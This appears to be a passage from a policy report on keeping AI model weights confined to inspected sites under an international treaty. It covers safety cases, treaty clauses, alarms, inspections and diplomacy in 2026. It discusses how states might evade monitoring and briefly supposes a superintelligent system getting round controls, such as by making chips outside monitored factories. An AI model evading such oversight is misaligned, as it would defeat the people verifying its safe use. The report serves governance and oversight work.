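Scher and Thiergart concede that verification would need new mechanisms for superintelligent systems, which would far exceed people at almost everything, and that trying to design those mechanisms now is "likely futile". Such a system might, for example, find a way to make advanced chips without the factories that governments monitor. Containment is therefore a plan for models below that level. An agreement meant to protect the world from superintelligence must stop anyone from building it, including inside the secure site.

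## Writing the mechanism into an agreement

Weight containment is expensive and intrusive, so an agreement should require it only where another obligation depends on it. Those obligations all concern what people do with a particular model after it has been trained.

### Obligations that need contained weights

Limits on use are the clearest case. Scher and Thiergart give the examples of a rule against using a model to make weapons and a rule that certain safety measures must always run alongside it. A state with a private copy of the model could break either rule without being detected.

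A joint project also needs containment. If several countries pay for a model together and agree to use it only through a shared site, without containment one of them could copy the weights and take them home. Harack and colleagues think states could verify agreements to pool resources even today, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, but a coal industry can't be copied and carried away as model weights can.

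A ban on large training runs doesn't require model weights to be contained. The verifier finds the chips, sets aside those that couldn't support a large run and checks what the others are being used for. Leaking an old model's weights wouldn't violate such a ban, although it would give a cheating state a better starting point for further training.

A requirement to test models before use falls in between. Inspectors can watch the tests almost anywhere, but the host could test one model and then use another. Containment would help inspectors check that the model in use is the one that was tested, because they would have only a few places to look.

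### One safety case from approval to daily checks

An agreement could also require the developer of every leading model to write a safety case, a structured argument that a given AI system, used in a given way, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An international body would approve or reject it.

Scher and Thiergart list four kinds of argument a developer might use. The model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), safeguards around it may prevent one (control), it may be able to cause one but reliably behave well (trustworthiness), or AI advisers that people already trust may vouch for it (deference).

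In the earlier example, a country wants a model to repair its own software and has promised not to attack other countries' power grids. A model that finds flaws can also help an attacker, so the developer can't argue that the model is unable to do harm. Trustworthiness would be hard to show. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Deferring to advisers would require the same evidence about them. That leaves the developer with control, which depends on safeguards that a copy of the model outside the site would not have.

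Before training starts, the developer submits a plan covering the model's design, training data, tests, filters and intended uses. If the international body approves it, trusted computers replay short segments of the training run to check that the developer is following the plan. The computers may also need to repeat some of the experiments described in the safety case, to confirm that the developer ran them.

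When training ends, the developer tests the model in front of inspectors. If it is much better at hacking than the safety case assumed, the body has to reconsider its approval. Otherwise, both sides record hashes of the weights and the filter software, and the repair team can start work.

On an ordinary day, the site confirms that the weights and the filter still match those hashes. The filter screens every request, and the sealed room replays a random sample of the answers. Reviewers read the flagged requests and check whether each concerns software that the country runs. If another ministry wants to use the model for something else, the developer needs a new safety case.

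That last rule gives the host a reason to cheat. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer approved to use a model only for AI research could not use it to run a pharmaceutical company, however profitable that might be. Following a safety case can also be costly or technically difficult.

Scher and Thiergart think such checks would probably work if engineers developed the right technology. Until then, inspectors would have to review much of the code themselves. The checks would show only that the developer had followed the safety case, which could still be wrong about the danger.

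### The clauses to settle

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, is a full draft treaty for chips with 15 articles. None of the articles confines weights to a site, but several of the rules for chips could be adapted to weights.

| Subject | Rule for chips in the MIRI draft | Possible rule for weights |
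|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Few enough to monitor; a technical body can order further consolidation | One working site and one locked backup |
| Register | Due within 120 days, then updated at least every 90 days | A list of every copy and storage device, updated at each change |
| Transfers | 14 days' notice, approval, and a chance for inspectors to watch | The same, using an encrypted drive that both sides escort |
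| Repairs and disposal | Broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction | Any part that can store data stays on site until both sides watch its destruction |
| Routine inspection | Continuous checks on site | Staff from the verifier present day and night |

Deciding which models to contain is harder. The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Its drafters would have preferred limits based on ability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Containment has the same problem because it should begin before there is a model to test.

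The parties can release a contained model if tests show that it is harmless, but they can't contain a model that people have already downloaded. This favours a low threshold for containment and a clear procedure for release. A threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, judging by what its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed about their training that December.

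The definition also has to include every version saved during training, along with compressed, retrained and partial copies. One clause in the MIRI draft would have to change, because it requires a party to give the technical body, on request, copies of any model from a monitored training run, including the finished one. Under containment, the technical body would test the model at the site instead.

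For new models, containment should begin at the start of training, with the random initial weights. Existing models are harder to contain. If the host had 120 days to bring their weights to a declared site, as it would have for its chips, it could secretly copy them first and still meet the deadline. An agreement can still cover these models, but the verifier should place little confidence in the claim that no other copies exist.

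The emergency rule should be stricter for weights than for chips. Under the draft, a party may move chips for safety or security reasons and report it afterwards. If the same rule applied to weights, a host could use a small fire as a pretext to carry them away. It would be safer to leave the copy in the burning building and restore the model from the backup site, which needs only a few terabytes of encrypted storage.

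Inspectors at the declared site can't look for copies elsewhere. The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected violations, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. Each requires consensus on an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A containment agreement should not let a state vote on its own inspection. Twenty-four hours is also long enough to wipe or hide a small computer, although officials may watch the site and search people who leave.

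Alarm thresholds should apply to the whole site. The running score described earlier limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% for each server. If 100 servers were each independently at that limit, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. The parties will also have to adjust the thresholds as methods improve. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same rule would suit alarm thresholds, provided the head could only make the alarms more sensitive.

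The response to an alarm has to begin much faster than diplomacy can. The draft's dispute procedure gives a party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, but the weights of Kimi K3 could leave over a fast link in two minutes. An alarm should therefore close the link automatically, and the link should stay closed until both sides agree to reopen it. The five days for explanation should start when the link closes. A false alarm could leave the host unable to use the model for a week, which is another reason to keep false alarms rare.

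If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities. These could stop a forbidden training run, but bombing the declared site would not destroy a copy of the weights that had already left it.

Withdrawal is probably the most difficult clause. Under the MIRI draft, a party must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable. The parties could also agree to delete every copy of the weights while both sides watched. But a government leaving to use the model freely might expel the inspectors and keep the machines already running the model, even if the verifier held half the key to the stored copies.

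The drafters mention several stronger measures they left out. Each side could have a switch that permanently disables the other's chips, or the chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working. The parties could also put important sites in a third country, which could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This would make it harder for the owner to take the weights, but the third country might be tempted to take them.

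### Keeping the site apart

Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and from data centres that do other work. Harack and colleagues also include distance from sensitive sites among their best practices for verification.

The host would have less reason to restrict or refuse inspections if the data centre were separate from any military base, where a foreign inspector might learn things that have nothing to do with AI. A strike on a separate site would also be less likely to look like the start of a war.

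Ordinary computing creates a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that in 2024 more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI work. If a government's payroll system shared a building with a contained model, inspectors would have to check the payroll traffic too, because stolen weights could leave with it. Repair staff and delivery drivers for the payroll system would also need searching.

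The MIRI draft asks parties to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, but concedes that separation isn't strictly necessary and may be more trouble than it is worth. That may be true of a rule about chips, but the case for separation is much stronger for weights, because each additional cable or visitor is another way they could leave the data centre.

The draft also permits less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, such as those of intelligence agencies. This makes a treaty about chips easier to accept. But if the contained model were in one of those facilities, the less intrusive checks would apply to the site the verifier most needed to inspect.

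### Measures outside the site

Containment needs chip tracking to make it harder for anyone to train an equivalent model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This seems practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML.

The verifier also needs people who can report a hidden copy. The draft gives whistleblowers anonymous channels and cancels any contract that would silence them. Parties would offer them and their families asylum. Two American laws are precedents for this. One from 1949 let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and one from 1992 offered up to 750 visas to Soviet weapons scientists and other experts. Paying informants might bring more reports, but the drafters warn that governments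 may see it as bribing their citizens.

Interviews can reach people who wouldn't come forward. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. A site that only ran models would have far fewer employees, so the verifier could interview all of them every year.

Intelligence services would look for hidden chips and for signs that a state was secretly using a powerful model. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could roughly judge a model's ability from its economic or military effects. But they expect AI research and cyber operations to be hard to detect, and a cheating state might well want a copy of the weights for either purpose. The MIRI draft bans parties from interfering with each other's satellites and similar equipment, or deliberately hiding things from that equipment, as earlier arms treaties did.

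### Chips and weights in the main proposals

The MIRI draft controls weights indirectly, by requiring parties to declare any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3 takes up about 1,600 GB. A machine that holds the whole model in its chips' memory would therefore have to be in a monitored facility, even if it had only eight chips. A 100 GB model would fit on two H100s, so it could legally run anywhere.

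The draft permits the use of existing models, and its drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption now looks weaker, because the AI Security Institute's letter from November 2026 describes AI companies increasingly using AI to build their next models. This strengthens the case for a treaty meant to stop AI progress to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

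Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with seven other proposals. Three are Scher and Thiergart's survey, the report by Harack and colleagues, and the report by Baker and colleagues. The other four are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues.

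Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations inside monitored facilities, making sure new chips go to those facilities, and finding hidden chips. The table shows how many types of measure they found for each task.

| Proposal | Monitored facilities (of 15) | New chips (of 11) | Hidden chips (of 8) | Ban on training above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 11 | 9 | 6 | 10^24 operations |
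| Scher and Thiergart | 11 | 6 | 7 | None set |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 | None set |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 | None set |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10^25 operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10^27 operations |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 | 10^27 operations |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 | None set |

The counts show which measures the proposals focus on, but a higher count doesn't make a proposal better, since one strong measure may be worth several weak ones. Two of the four proposals that set a limit on training include no measure for finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the task most likely to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips. Only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities.

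The comparison has no category for keeping weights in one place, although Scher and Thiergart suggest it, as do Harack and colleagues. This leaves out one of the best arguments for containment. Inspectors may never find eight chips in a basement, but those chips can't run a model whose weights have stayed inside the declared site. They could still run a model that anyone can download, so containment helps only while the contained model is more capable than the public ones.

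Koopmanschap and Barten judge only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and what should happen after someone detects a violation. These issues may well determine whether governments accept containment.

### The costs

The MIRI draft lets companies keep their data centres and use their chips remotely. Containment would cost companies more because they could not put copies of a model near customers around the world or let a bank run it on its own machines. Every user would depend on one or two sites and a low-bandwidth link, so a company with hundreds of millions of customers would lose most of its business from that model.

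The host also has to reveal something about its work, though Scher and Thiergart note that cameras are much less intrusive than replaying computations. They expect the danger from AI to outweigh such drawbacks in most cases, but a government that thinks the danger is small would weigh them differently.

Keeping a powerful model in one place creates dangers. A fire or missile could put the model out of use, and a small group of officials could end up with sole access to the most capable system in the country. Scher and his MIRI colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. The verifier's records might discourage a government from using a contained model against its own citizens, but only if the agreement forbids that use, because foreign inspectors would otherwise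 have no reason to object.

These costs are a good reason to contain only a few models. They are easiest to justify for a model that is well ahead of anything public and has a few important uses.

### Starting with inspectors and cameras

Many of the technical checks need years of work, but inspectors and cameras are available now. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to the MIRI draft. Starting early would also let both sides practise, settle small disputes and find faults in the procedures before more depended on them.

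A treaty can be limited to what its parties can check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The MIRI drafters consider a similar approach for chips, in which parties would declare the largest data centres within ten days and smaller ones later, but they warn that a slow start gives states more time to hide chips.

If the checks on weights are weak in the first year, the whole agreement could fail. Cameras can't show what data contains, and guards may miss a memory card. If a copy leaves while the parties are still building better checks, those checks will protect a model the host is already using elsewhere. Early inspectors would also need more access to code, so the host's secrets could be most at risk in the first years.

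The parties could avoid much of this by starting with tight restrictions and relaxing them later. At first the site would have no outside link. A few approved people would use the model in the building and take out short printed results that both sides had read. Engineers could add a slow link once they had tested the taps and replay. The draft has a similar rule for chips, which must stay switched off if the technical body can't verify their use. A site without a link would be less useful, but guards and inspectors could protect it with much less new technology.

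### Diplomacy in late 2026

No known agreement in force requires a state to keep a model's weights at a declared site and let another state check that they are there. When the MIRI draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, its abstract still said that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

Governments have since agreed to much less demanding measures. In September, all the G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation of AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Later that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The MIRI drafters had recommended hotlines between the two governments as an early step. A containment agreement could use such a channel to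 report alarms.

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent abroad.

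Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
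- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The third aim comes closest to verification, but it concerns checks on companies, and containment also requires checks on governments. The published outline does not mention model weights or inspectors from other countries.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. American support is doubtful. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

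A containment clause is therefore unlikely to be ready for Manchester. It would be more realistic to ask two or three governments to build a small trial site with a harmless model, let foreign inspectors try to catch staged leaks, and publish what the inspectors missed.
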